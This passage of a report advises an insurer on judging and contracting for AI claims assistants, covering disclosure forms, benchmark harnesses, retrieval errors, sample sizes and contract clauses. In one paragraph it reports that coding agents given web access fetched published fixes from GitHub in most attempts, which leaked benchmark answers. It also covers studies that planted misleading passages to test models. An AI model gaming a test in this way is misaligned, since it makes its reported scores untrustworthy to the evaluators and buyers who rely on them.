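The case for a standard is that it would make comparison easier, reduce work and lead to more testing. NTIA argued in 2024 that differences between developers' documents made meaningful comparison difficult, and likened idiosyncratic technical documents to dense privacy notices. A common layout would help only if vendors also counted errors the same way or at least explained how they counted them, as the legal research tools showed.

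The claim that standard formats save work is easier to believe. According to Amironesei and Dunietz, many organisations, especially in industry, told NIST that standard documents would take less time and expertise to write and to read. A small insurer would benefit the most, because it can't afford to design its own questionnaire and may not know what to ask.

It is less certain that a form leads vendors to test more. Amironesei and Dunietz expect that developers who have to describe how their tests cover the intended uses will notice situations they forgot to test. This is plausible, but over half of the GovAI forms contained no results, so having to leave a box empty evidently doesn't put enough pressure on vendors. Buyers need to score a bid lower when a number is missing.

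### Objections to a standard form

A completed form can make a vendor look as though it has tested its product well. Kuehnert and colleagues found that FactSheets can create an appearance of disclosure without giving the reader any means of checking it. A form that accepts only a number or "not measured" would reduce the problem, because a vendor couldn't give a vague answer like "high accuracy". A dishonest vendor could still invent a number, so the buyer has to repeat part of the test, and treat the answers as unverified claims until it has done so.

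Vendors may also tune their products or their tests to the form. If every buyer asks about handwritten invoices, vendors will work on handwriting, which is good, but they may also test on unusually neat handwriting. Vladimirova and colleagues showed how much the choice of test can matter when they had a small Qwen model write about men and women of two religions and counted stereotyped words. The worst rate exceeded 5% for every group when the model continued a story, but the rate stayed below 5% for every group when it wrote a personnel memo. An auditor could honestly have published either result. The form should therefore describe the test material in enough detail for a buyer to judge whether it resembles real work, and the buyer should keep some test files that no vendor has seen.

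The concern about attackers is serious for an insurer, because a fraudster who reads that a claims assistant misreads 11% of handwritten invoices might start submitting them. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that test results can be useful to both buyers and malicious users. They also expect public documents to contain less than those for customers. A vendor could therefore publish that handwriting is a weak condition and give customers the exact error rate under a confidentiality agreement. The fraudster would still learn something, but the insurer would know to have a person check handwritten invoices.

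Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding error rates. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that competitors could use public-records laws to obtain anything a vendor sent to a government. They mainly wanted to protect their methods, including prompts and the way they adapted a model. An error rate on handwritten invoices reveals none of that. It could embarrass a vendor, but that doesn't make it a trade secret. A private insurer can also promise confidentiality more easily than a city can. Some vendors said they couldn't describe the training data of a model they had licensed from someone else. That is a fair reason to leave the training field blank, but not the fields for test results.

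Disclosure forms should be shorter, with the technical detail in an annex, to meet the objection that nobody reads them. One city finance specialist told researchers that they didn't care how the AI was programmed, only how it solved the problem. The sample FactSheet illustrates the mismatch, since its most detailed figures concern resistance to a type of technical attack that few procurement officers will have heard of. NTIA reported support for layered disclosure, with a brief summary for most readers and full documentation for experts. A finance specialist could understand a table showing how many invoices were tested and how many the system got wrong, and would need to read it only when buying or renewing the product.

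A single format also has to serve very different products. A field on background noise is vital for speech recognition but of little use for a sepsis alert or a claims assistant. NIST's profiles would largely solve this problem by adding fields for each industry to a common core. Products whose output has no single right answer are harder to cover. A vendor of software that drafts marketing copy can count false statements about the advertised product but can't give an error rate for dull writing. For long claim summaries, a vendor also has to choose whether to count individual wrong statements or summaries with at least one wrong statement. The common core can leave that choice to vendors as long as they state it.

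### The smallest useful form

Five fields would be enough to answer the four questions:

1. The product version, underlying model, settings and date of the test.
2. Where the test files came from, how many there were and who chose them.
3. What counted as an error, and who or what judged the answers.
4. The results for each condition, as counts.
5. Conditions that the vendor suspects are weak but hasn't measured.

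The fourth field does most of the work. A complete entry from the invented vendor in the first section, which tested its claims assistant on typed and handwritten invoices, might look like this:

| Invoices | Right, no warning | Right, with warning | Wrong, with warning | Wrong, no warning | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed (1,200) | 1,140 | 36 | 9 | 15 | 0 |
| Handwritten (400) | 276 | 80 | 13 | 31 | 0 |

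The insurer can calculate every rate it needs from these ten numbers, whatever the vendor means by "hallucination rate". The "wrong, no warning" column counts the confident failures, which are about 1% of typed files and 8% of handwritten ones. The table also shows how well the warnings identify errors. Among typed files, 20% of those with a warning are wrong, compared with 1.3% of the others, so staff gain a lot by checking the marked files first. Among handwritten files, the figures are 14% and 10%, so the warning hardly helps and the insurer should have a person check every file.

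If the product shows a confidence percentage instead of a warning, the vendor can replace the warning columns with ranges, such as 80–90%, and give the number of right and wrong answers in each.

Of the existing formats, the GovAI FactSheet is closest to the smallest useful form, because it describes the product on sale and includes a direct question about what makes errors more likely. NIST's draft is better organised and handles versions more carefully, but it describes a model. To finish the FactSheet, the coalition would need to add the version and test date, require a definition of an error, and replace the open question about performance with a table of counts. It could also delete some of the other questions, since vendors already leave many half-answered.

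## How a vendor's error figures carry over to a buyer's own work

A vendor that reports its results as counts for each condition has shown how often its product fails on the vendor's own test files. The insurer's files will differ, most simply in how many there are of each kind. If the vendor gives an error rate for each domain, the insurer can correct for that:

expected error rate = sum over domains of (share of the buyer's work in that domain × error rate in that domain)

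Suppose two models, X and Y, handle an insurer's household, motor and health claims. The vendor's test set is 80% household, 15% motor and 5% health, while the insurer's claims are 40% household, 20% motor and 40% health.

| Model | Household | Motor | Health | Average on the vendor's mix | Average on the insurer's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 5% | 30% | 3.85% | 13.8% |
| Y | 4% | 6% | 12% | 4.7% | 7.6% |

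For X on the vendor's mix, the sum is (0.80 × 2%) + (0.15 × 5%) + (0.05 × 30%) = 3.85%. An insurer that saw only the two test averages would choose X and get nearly twice as many errors as with Y, because those averages are accurate for the vendor's mix of claims but not for the insurer's own.

With the breakdown, the insurer can also see how its choice depends on its plans. Y makes fewer errors for any insurer with more than a tenth of its claims in health, however its other claims are divided. But if staff will read every health file anyway, X is better, because it makes 1.8 errors in the other two domains for every 100 claims received, compared with 2.8 for Y. If the insurer can run both models, using Y for health and X for the rest, its error rate is 6.6%.

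Rankings based on real averages can reverse in the same way. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trails it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. The gaps are small and index points aren't error rates, but a buyer looking for a coding assistant might well choose differently after seeing the software engineering scores.

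The kind of work can matter far more than the choice of model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, while differences between models explained 2.7%. Individual coding tasks vary more than classes of insurance claims, so the contrast would be smaller for an insurer. But counting last year's claims by type takes little effort, and the formula requires those counts.

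### Different inputs

The formula is accurate only if a model fails as often on the insurer's health claims as on the vendor's. It may not, because a domain's name can cover both easy and hard files. For example, Suvarna and colleagues used two sets of tasks, either of which a vendor could have described as "terminal tasks". GLM-5.2 failed about 27% of the easier set and 38% of the harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B failed 58% and 78%.

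"Health claims" is just as broad a label, since it may mean typed summaries from private hospitals at one insurer and photographs of pharmacy receipts at another. Language poses a similar risk, as AWS warned about Nova 2 Lite. An insurer with German and Polish files should treat them as separate domains until a test shows similar error rates.

### A different harness

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that the same model scores 62.7% with the benchmark's own software, its standard harness. ARC Prize, which runs the test, confirms both figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses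 to keep. The harness used for the 99.9% score, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, explains why this matters. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI switched on the two settings that prevent these losses, which it uses in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The settings would make little difference to a claims assistant that answers one short question. Without them, though, an assistant that reads a 300-page medical file could lose an exclusion on page 3 before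 it reaches the bill at the end.

Mixing the two harnesses makes progress look faster than it was. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, a rise of 92 points. With both models on the standard harness, the rise is about 55 points. The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model to reach 100% with a provider's adapter, but on the standard harness it scores 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

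Puzzle games that depend on memory are an extreme case, and researchers disagree about how much the harness matters on other tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a software-repair benchmark in one harness and 34% in another.

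Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, doubt many reported score gaps between harnesses, because nearly all come from single runs and some testers connected a harness badly to the benchmark. One harness they mention scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. They ran seven models through three production coding harnesses and repeated the runs with nothing changed. On the larger set of tasks, they could rule out a gap of more than five points in eight of 12 comparisons. Swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. But some harnesses did worse with particular models. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had hit the length limit, but it led one of them by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

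Other studies mostly support Liu and Han on the average effect. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range of scores across models was about five times as wide as the range across harnesses. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which uses investment-banking tasks that are closer to office work, found that the harness had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time. On 15 customer-service tasks in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 53% and 73% depending on the harness, but chance alone could account for 13 of those 20 points.

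The insurer, though, is buying one pairing of harness and model rather than the average harness, often a vendor's home-made harness with a model chosen partly for its price. Of the four harnesses that Suvarna and colleagues compared, the best for GLM-5.2 was the worst for the small model Tmax-9B. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that how well a ranking of models holds when the harness changes depends heavily on the work. Agreement between harnesses, where 1 is the maximum, was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another. A published score for the model alone is therefore decent evidence that the product won't be hopeless, but it doesn't reliably show which of two similar products is better.

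### Reasoning settings

ARC Prize also published GPT-6 Astra's results at each reasoning-effort setting, with the cost of each run. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
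| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The effort setting matters far more in the standard harness than in the adapter. A vendor that chose low effort in the standard harness to save money would have paid more than at maximum effort and got less than a third of the score, though low effort is usually cheaper on shorter tasks. Nobody could have predicted the standard harness's scores from the adapter's, so a score at the vendor's effort level is of little use unless it also comes from the vendor's harness.

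### Retrieval from the buyer's own files

Most claims assistants search the insurer's documents before they answer, and no vendor can include those documents in a published test. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) shows how much retrieved documents can change the result. The researchers gave three small models the same questions with different retrieved passages and told them when to abstain. The models answered at most 3% of the questions when the passages lacked the answer, but between 13.6% and 74.3%, depending on the model and the question set, when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer. Of the answers given after a misleading passage, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and 3% were right.

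A vendor that tests whether its system declines to answer when the answer has been removed from the files could truthfully report an almost perfect result. An insurer whose document store still holds the 2024 policy wording alongside the 2026 version may get a worse result.

Retrieval can also cause errors on questions the model would have got right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) supplied wrong passages for questions a model could answer correctly from memory. The answer became wrong for 20% of those passages with an ordinary setup and for 70% with AdaCAD, a technique that pushes the model towards the retrieved text when that text conflicts with its memory. An insurer usually wants the assistant to follow the documents, since no model knows its policies from memory, but then each outdated document is more likely to cause a wrong answer.

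Because both studies planted the misleading passages, they measure only how models react to a bad document. The insurer would have to find out how often its own search returns one.

A system can also err by treating missing information as evidence that something didn't happen. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a system that found information about 2018 but nothing about fundraising, and concluded that no fundraising had taken place. A claims assistant could make the same mistake with a file that doesn't mention earlier claims, and report that the customer has never made one.

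### Test questions the model has already seen

A model can do well on a public test because the questions or answers were in its training data. To limit this, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports leading scores only on non-public puzzle sets. Answers can also leak during the test. When Liu and Han first let their agents use the web, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of their attempts. They threw those runs out and cut off the network. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* relays a report that an official agent for one customer-service benchmark loads worked examples that overlap with the test questions.

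This can happen even when the vendor is honest, and none of these sources measures how much it inflates a typical score. The insurer can avoid the problem by testing the product on its own closed claims, which have never been public. Those claims stop being a clean test once the vendor has used them to tune the product.

### Updates under the same name

Test results also go out of date. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and others tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using an API name that the provider can reassign to a newer version. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

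Asking for a dated model version should help, though perhaps not always. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o. An effect that had averaged 1.18 in May 2026 was zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that their procedure and the model's address were the same, and concluded that only a silent update could explain the change. They inferred this from one case, and a change in the software that serves the model might look the same from outside. In a small manual test reported in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next, but a single change could also be ordinary randomness.

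*Silent Updates* (2026) warns that a developer's documents may describe a different model from the one in service. The harness changes too. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular coding harnesses release more than two updates a day, although 35 successive releases of one of them brought no significant change in score.

The insurer can check for changes by keeping a fixed set of claims and rerunning it. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for this, the share of requests on which the type of outcome differs between two versions:

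drift = requests with a different type of outcome ÷ all requests

Drift is the share of requests whose type of outcome changes after an update, where the types include answering, abstaining and passing the case to a person. If an insurer reruns 400 claims after an update and 30 change from "uncertain" to plain answers, drift is 7.5%, even if accuracy is unchanged. The measure doesn't count answers that change from right to wrong, so the insurer has to score correctness as well. *RADE* also recommends adding a fresh set of requests each time, which would show problems with new kinds of file.

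A drift of 7.5% may be ordinary variation between runs. When Liu and Han reran an unchanged setup on the 45 hardest coding tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed. The insurer should therefore run the old version twice and measure how much the results differ before attributing the drift to an update.

### Designing a test

The insurer can avoid all of these differences by testing the actual product on its own claims. It needs the vendor's cooperation to do this, because a private company has no testing right like the one in the GSA clause unless it negotiates one.

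The insurer should itself draw closed claims at random within each domain. Taking equal numbers from each domain gives a usable error rate for the small ones, and the formula then restores the real proportions. Random selection matters because an employee asked for "some typical files" will tend to pick complete, legible ones. The insurer should separately test and report claims designed to make the assistant fail: a file with the discharge summary removed, one with last year's policy added, and one in which two documents disagree. For the last kind, *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) sensibly fails a reply of "insufficient information" unless it identifies the conflict, because a handler who reads that reply would look for a missing document instead of comparing the two that disagree.

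The vendor then runs the claims with the settings that the insurer's staff will use, and the insurer records the version, the date and the effort level. For each output, the insurer also records what the assistant showed about its certainty: a percentage, a warning, a refusal or nothing. A post on the practitioner's blog tianpan.co recommends doing at least three runs and reporting the spread beside the average. Repeated runs show how consistent the product's outputs are, but 100 claims run three times are still a sample of 100 claims.

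Grading should be blind. The grader should see the file and the output, but not the vendor's name or the assistant's confidence, because a grader who knows the assistant was 98% sure will look less hard for a mistake. If there are several bidders, somebody should remove the product names and shuffle the outputs. The insurer's own decision on the claim is a useful reference, but it may be wrong too, so a second grader should review any disagreement with it.

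### Deciding what goes unchecked

The recorded confidence lets the insurer decide which outputs staff can skip. If a check costs €5 and an undetected error costs €500 on average, checking pays for itself wherever more than 1% of outputs are wrong, assuming the check catches the error. Here are invented results for 1,000 household claims:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
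| 95% or more | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 90% to under 95% | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| 80% to under 90% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Under 80% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The cut-off should be 95% rather than 90%. A 90% cut-off would leave 700 outputs unchecked with 8 errors, a seemingly acceptable rate of 1.1%, but the 200 outputs between 90% and 95% have an error rate of 3%. Checking those 200 costs €1,000 and prevents errors worth €3,000. Checking the 500 above 95% would cost €2,500 and prevent errors worth only €1,000.

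A cut-off chosen this way will perform slightly better on these claims than on new ones, because the insurer picked it to suit them. The insurer needs to confirm it on a second sample and choose a separate cut-off for each domain, since one of Moon's cut-offs failed to carry over even from one set of trivia questions to another.

### How many claims

If 300 randomly chosen claims contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the three-divided-by-sample-size rule from the Pieces case. A system with a 1% error rate would get through 300 claims without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 is 0.049). At ten minutes a claim, grading 300 takes 50 hours.

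That bound applies only to the group the claims came from. If the 300 claims are split equally among three domains, finding no errors bounds each domain's error rate at about 3%. To support a 1% limit on the unchecked outputs, all 300 must be above the cut-off. In the household example, half the outputs are, so the insurer would need about 600 claims.

When a small sample contains errors, the true error rate could still fall within a wide range. Five errors in 100 claims are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%. Fifteen errors in 300 claims is also a 5% error rate, but the larger sample narrows the range to about 3% to 8%.

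Comparing vendors is harder still. Liu and Han calculate that a tester would detect a 12-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time with 45 tasks, and a 5-point difference four times in five with 445. An insurer would need roughly 9,000 claims per model to have the same four-in-five chance of telling X from Y by their averages on the vendor's mix, 3.85% and 4.7%. On health claims, where the rates are 30% and 12%, about 80 per model would be enough. A small insurer should therefore spend its grading hours on the domain where it suspects the products differ most.

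### What the insurer's own test will miss

A sample of 300 claims is enough to find common errors. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 claims has only a 3% chance of appearing in it, yet an insurer that processes 500,000 claims a year would see that failure about 50 times. That may be tolerable if each failure costs a few hundred euros, but not if each one wrongly denies someone cancer treatment.

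The insurer also can't sample a domain it hasn't thought of. Last year's files contain no claims under next year's policy, and perhaps none from a region that hasn't flooded before. An employee may also start using the assistant for something nobody planned, such as translating letters, so that use won't have been tested.

The vendor is much better placed to find both kinds of failure. If it has 50 customers of this size, it handles 25 million claims a year, and the one-in-10,000 failure happens 2,500 times. Some customers will have reported it. Other insurers will also have tried the product on floods, translations and policies this buyer has never sold.

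A rare failure can be easy to test for if the vendor discloses what triggers it. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant misreads one hospital's discharge form half the time, and that form appears in one claim in 5,000. The failure rate across all claims is then one in 10,000, so a small random sample will almost certainly miss it. If the vendor names the form, the insurer can pull 20 examples from its archive and expect to see about ten errors.

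## What a buyer should demand, and how to write it into a contract

Standard contracts give a vendor little reason to name that hospital form. The large developers leave nearly all the risk of a wrong answer with the customer, and vendors that build on their models tend to pass that risk on to their own customers. An insurer that wants error figures it can rely on has to negotiate for them.

### What standard terms promise

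Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. Customers must also tell their own users to check factual statements before relying on them. Anthropic disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate or complete. It will defend a customer accused of infringing intellectual property, but not one sued by a policyholder whose claim was wrongly refused.

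Anthropic's system cards probably don't form part of this contract. The company lists the documents that do, such as its usage policy and price list, but doesn't name the cards. It also states that the terms replace all other understandings about the services, so a customer would struggle to enforce a score from a card or a figure from a salesperson's email.

OpenAI promises slightly more. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, it warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" to their documentation, including documentation it makes publicly available. A customer could argue that this includes a system card, but that might not help much. The Astra card, for example, reports how often the model erred on flagged ChatGPT conversations, and that report would still be accurate if the model misread a customer's medical bills. Under the same agreement, customers are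 solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of outputs. Federal buyers start from the same sentence, which appears in the copy of OpenAI's terms on the website of Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government.

Both companies generally exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap their liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas reports the same limits in the version of OpenAI's agreement dated January 1, 2026.

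Suppose an insurer pays €200,000 a year for an assistant that handles 500,000 claims, and 1% of them end in an error that nobody catches. At €500 each, those 5,000 errors cost €2.5 million. Even if every error breached the contract and all the losses counted as direct, the cap would limit compensation to €200,000, or 8% of the loss.

A vendor that builds on these models can offer its own customers better terms, but it carries the extra risk itself. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires the vendor to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims about the vendor's application. Unsurprisingly, vendors copy the disclaimers. The software company IPsoft tells customers that outputs are "not tested, verified, endorsed or guaranteed to be accurate, complete or current". Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* shows a clause from three software agreements that binds the customer to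 Anthropic's latest terms and repeats Anthropic's accuracy warning.

An insurer that negotiates better terms has to put them in the order form. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gives that form priority over the standard terms but disregards any conditions in the customer's own purchase order. An accuracy clause in the order form could therefore override the disclaimers in the standard terms. The clause should also state that it prevails over OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which take precedence over the main agreement and which OpenAI last updated on November 13. Most later changes to OpenAI's terms don't apply to a signed order form, but customers who order through a web page don't get that protection.

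### Model changes, retirement and insurance

If an update materially reduces what OpenAI's services can do, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave. ConductAtlas quotes the same deadline from the current version of the terms. In those five days, one person working full time could grade about 240 claims at ten minutes each. OpenAI might also argue that a higher error rate is not a loss of functionality, in which case the right to leave wouldn't apply.

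Vendors differ widely in how much notice they give before retiring a model. Anthropic gave developers 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by Zava's count. Google Cloud must give 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service or material functionality, according to ConductAtlas's summary of the terms dated October 12, 2026. It is unclear whether a single model version counts as material functionality.

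Buyers get much weaker protection with preview products. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* still include Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro among these products, although customers may use both commercially on Google's agent platform. Under Google Cloud's *Términos Específicos del Servicio*, a 2025 Spanish edition of its service terms, Google may change or withdraw a preview product at any time without notice. Its liability for a preview product is capped at $25,000 or the agreement's usual limit, whichever is lower. A vendor could build a claims assistant on such a model without its customers realising, so an insurer should ask whether the model is a preview.

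Insurance may not cover the remaining loss. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a commercial insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies. A buyer should check its own professional liability policy for such exclusions and ask to see the vendor's, because a small vendor that has promised to pay €2 million may be unable to do so if its insurance excludes the loss.

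### Seven demands, in order of value for cost

The insurer should first ask for a dated list of the failure conditions the vendor knows about in the version on sale. This should take the vendor a few hours, since its support staff will know which files go wrong. The insurer can check the list by running about 20 closed claims through the assistant for each condition, plus 20 for a condition it suspects but the vendor left out. If the assistant fails on half of those last 20, the vendor either doesn't know its product well or isn't being open about it. A vendor that won't write a list may still discuss weak spots in a call with its engineers. The insurer can then email its notes to the engineers and ask for corrections.

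Next, the insurer should ask for error rates for each domain or type of document, given as counts, with the test design in the short form proposed earlier. It can ask to see 20 of the graded files, including some that the vendor marked wrong, and then test a sample of its own. If the vendor reports a 2% error rate and the insurer finds eight errors in 100 similar claims, the difference is unlikely to be chance, because a true rate of 2% would produce eight or more errors in only about one in a thousand such samples. Either the insurer's files are harder or the vendor counted differently. An average with no breakdown isn't acceptable, though the vendor can answer "not measured" for some conditions if the insurer can test them itself.

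The third demand is for a way to tell which outputs are likely to be wrong. The vendor should show how many right and wrong outputs carried a warning and how often the system abstained. Better still, it can attach a machine-readable confidence score to each output. The insurer can then set a cut-off based on its own claims, and can test the scores by grading a few hundred outputs and checking whether the errors mostly have low confidence. If the vendor offers no such signal, the insurer can process each claim twice and have a person review any disagreements. That roughly doubles the running cost and misses errors that both runs repeat. Huang and colleagues found such repeats common, so it is better to use a different model for the second run.

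The insurer would learn more from a trial of the deployed system before signing than from any of these documents. The trial comes fourth only because the insurer would have to spend 50 hours or more on grading. The vendor must provide the product with its final settings and the insurer's policies loaded. After launch, the insurer should rerun some of the trial claims to confirm it received the version it tested. Google Cloud's 2025 terms let customers benchmark its services. A customer who publishes the results must include enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and must let Google test the customer's own public products in return. A vendor that refuses a free trial may agree to a three-month paid pilot that the insurer can leave without penalty.

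The fifth demand is notice of model changes, with time to run the old and new versions side by side. Zava suggests asking exactly when the test period starts and how the buyer will access the new model while the old one is still available. The insurer should also ask for the developer's own retirement notice, to see how long the vendor waited before passing it on. It should keep its test files and scoring software outside the vendor's tools, because those tools can be retired too. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on November 30, the same day Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5. If the vendor can't promise notice, the insurer can ask for a dated model version and rerun a fixed set of claims every month.

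Vendors with many customers should also share a record of the failures those customers report. A quarterly list without customers' names would be enough if it gave the type of input, the version, what went wrong and whether the vendor fixed it. The buyer can check the record by reporting a few real failures and seeing whether they appear in the next list. The record won't give an error rate, since nobody reports the errors they miss, and a long list may only mean that customers are careful. If the vendor refuses, two or three of its existing customers may be willing to describe their problems over the phone.

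The last demand is a warranty that all these statements are accurate, with a remedy if they aren't. It comes last because lawyers can spend weeks on it and the compensation will probably be capped well below a serious loss. But it will make someone at the vendor check the figures before signing, which may be worth more than the compensation. If the vendor won't give a warranty, the insurer can ask to attach the vendor's written answers to the contract, with the right to terminate if one proves false.

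### Two sample clauses

An insurer's lawyers would need to adapt these clauses to local law. The first covers what the vendor discloses:

> 1. Annex A reports the Supplier's tests of the Product and lists every failure condition known to the Supplier on the date shown.
> 2. The Supplier warrants that Annex A is accurate and omits no known failure condition. It does not warrant that the Customer will see the same error rates.
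> 3. The Supplier will tell the Customer about any new failure condition within 30 days of learning of it.
> 4. If the Supplier breaches this clause, and complying would have changed a reasonable customer's decision to buy the Product or how it checked outputs, the Customer may end the contract immediately. The Supplier will refund the last 12 months' fees and pay the reasonable cost of rechecking affected outputs, up to a total of twice the annual fees.
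> 5. This clause prevails over any conflicting term, including any limit on liability.

The annex should define "known", because Part 1 depends on it. A workable definition is that a condition is known if the vendor has measured at least twice the average error rate under that condition, or has confirmed the problem after a customer reported it. Without a definition, a vendor could describe an 11% error rate on handwriting as normal variation.

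A careful vendor can accept the clause because under Part 2 it promises only that it reported its tests honestly. An insurer that gets worse results on its own files has no claim under Part 2 unless the annex was wrong or incomplete. Part 3 keeps the list current and gives the vendor 30 days to confirm a report and pass it on.

Part 4 excludes trivial mistakes, such as a misprinted file count. It also covers the cost of rechecking past work, which buyers easily forget. If the insurer learns in June that the assistant has been misreading a form since January, it has to go back through six months of claims. With annual fees of €200,000, it would get that money back plus another €200,000, enough to recheck 40,000 claims at €5 each. Part 5 is necessary because the vendor's standard terms would otherwise disclaim accuracy and might cap the payment at one year's fees.

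The second clause covers changes to the model:

> (1) The Supplier will give 30 days' notice before changing the Product's model, instructions or default settings in a way that could affect its outputs. (2) During the notice period, the Customer may run the old and new versions on its own files at no extra charge, up to 2,000 outputs. (3) If the error rate on the agreed test rises by more than two percentage points, and a second sample confirms the rise, the Customer may end the contract and receive a refund of prepaid fees. (4) If another company gives the Supplier less notice of such a change, the Supplier will forward that notice within two business days and provide the new version as soon as it can. (5) The Supplier may fix an urgent security problem immediately and give notice afterwards.

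Part 1 includes instructions and settings because either can change the error rate while the model's name stays the same. Part 2 gives the insurer a way to use the notice period. The limit of 2,000 outputs protects the vendor from an unlimited bill.

The second sample in part 3 protects the vendor from a chance result. Suppose both versions have a true error rate of 5% and the insurer tests each on a separate set of 400 claims. Chance alone would make the new version look more than two points worse about one time in 12. The probability of that happening with two separate pairs of samples is below 1%. The insurer needs enough staff to exercise this right. If it has already graded the old version's first 400 outputs, the two rounds leave 1,200 outputs to grade, which would take two people about two and a half weeks.

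Part 4 borrows from the federal GSA clause because a vendor can't keep a model running after its developer retires it. Part 5 prevents the contract from delaying a repair that protects the insurer's own data. A stricter draft would define "urgent" so that the vendor couldn't use Part 5 for an ordinary model upgrade.

### Stakes, bargaining power and resellers

A tool that drafts letters for staff to edit needs far fewer safeguards than one that recommends whether to pay a claim.

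| Demand | Drafting aid | Claims decision |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure conditions | A short list by email | A dated annex to the contract |
| Error rates | The developer's published figures | Counts by claim and document type, for the vendor's product |
| Doubt | Unnecessary if staff read every letter closely | A warning or confidence figure for each important fact |
| Testing before signing | About 50 letters in a trial account | Several hundred closed claims |
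| Model changes | A release note | 30 days with both versions |
| Reported failures | A public page of known problems | A quarterly list covering all customers |
| Warranty | The right to cancel monthly | An accuracy warranty with a refund and rechecking costs |

The left column is no longer adequate once staff start sending letters without reading them. An insurer can watch for this by measuring how often staff edit the drafts. If they change almost nothing for a month, either the drafts are excellent or staff aren't reading them.

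The right column also needs to name a person who can decide to stop using the product. OpenAI's service terms make customers responsible for what its agents do, including making payments, so the insurer can't leave that decision to the developer.

A large insurer can negotiate all seven demands because its business is worth several days of a vendor's time. A broker with six staff will probably have to accept the standard terms, but before it pays, it can still email the vendor to ask which inputs cause the most errors and which model version the product uses. It should also choose a monthly subscription over a discounted three-year contract, and test the product on 50 files during the trial period. Several small firms could also negotiate together through a trade association, after taking advice on competition law.

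A reseller may know almost nothing about the product's errors. If it has never seen a test result, the insurer would be unwise to accept the first sample clause from it, because the reseller would have no basis for that promise. The insurer can ask the reseller to forward its questions, arrange a call with the vendor and allow a test. The reseller can then make a narrower promise that it has passed on everything it received about the product's errors and will forward notices of model changes within two business days.

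The insurer should also find out who would pay any service credits and refunds. Under Google Cloud's 2025 terms, a customer who orders through a reseller gets them only from that reseller, even if it also has a direct agreement with Google. If the reseller goes out of business, the insurer may have no way to get a refund, even though the product continues to run.

### What published guidance recommends

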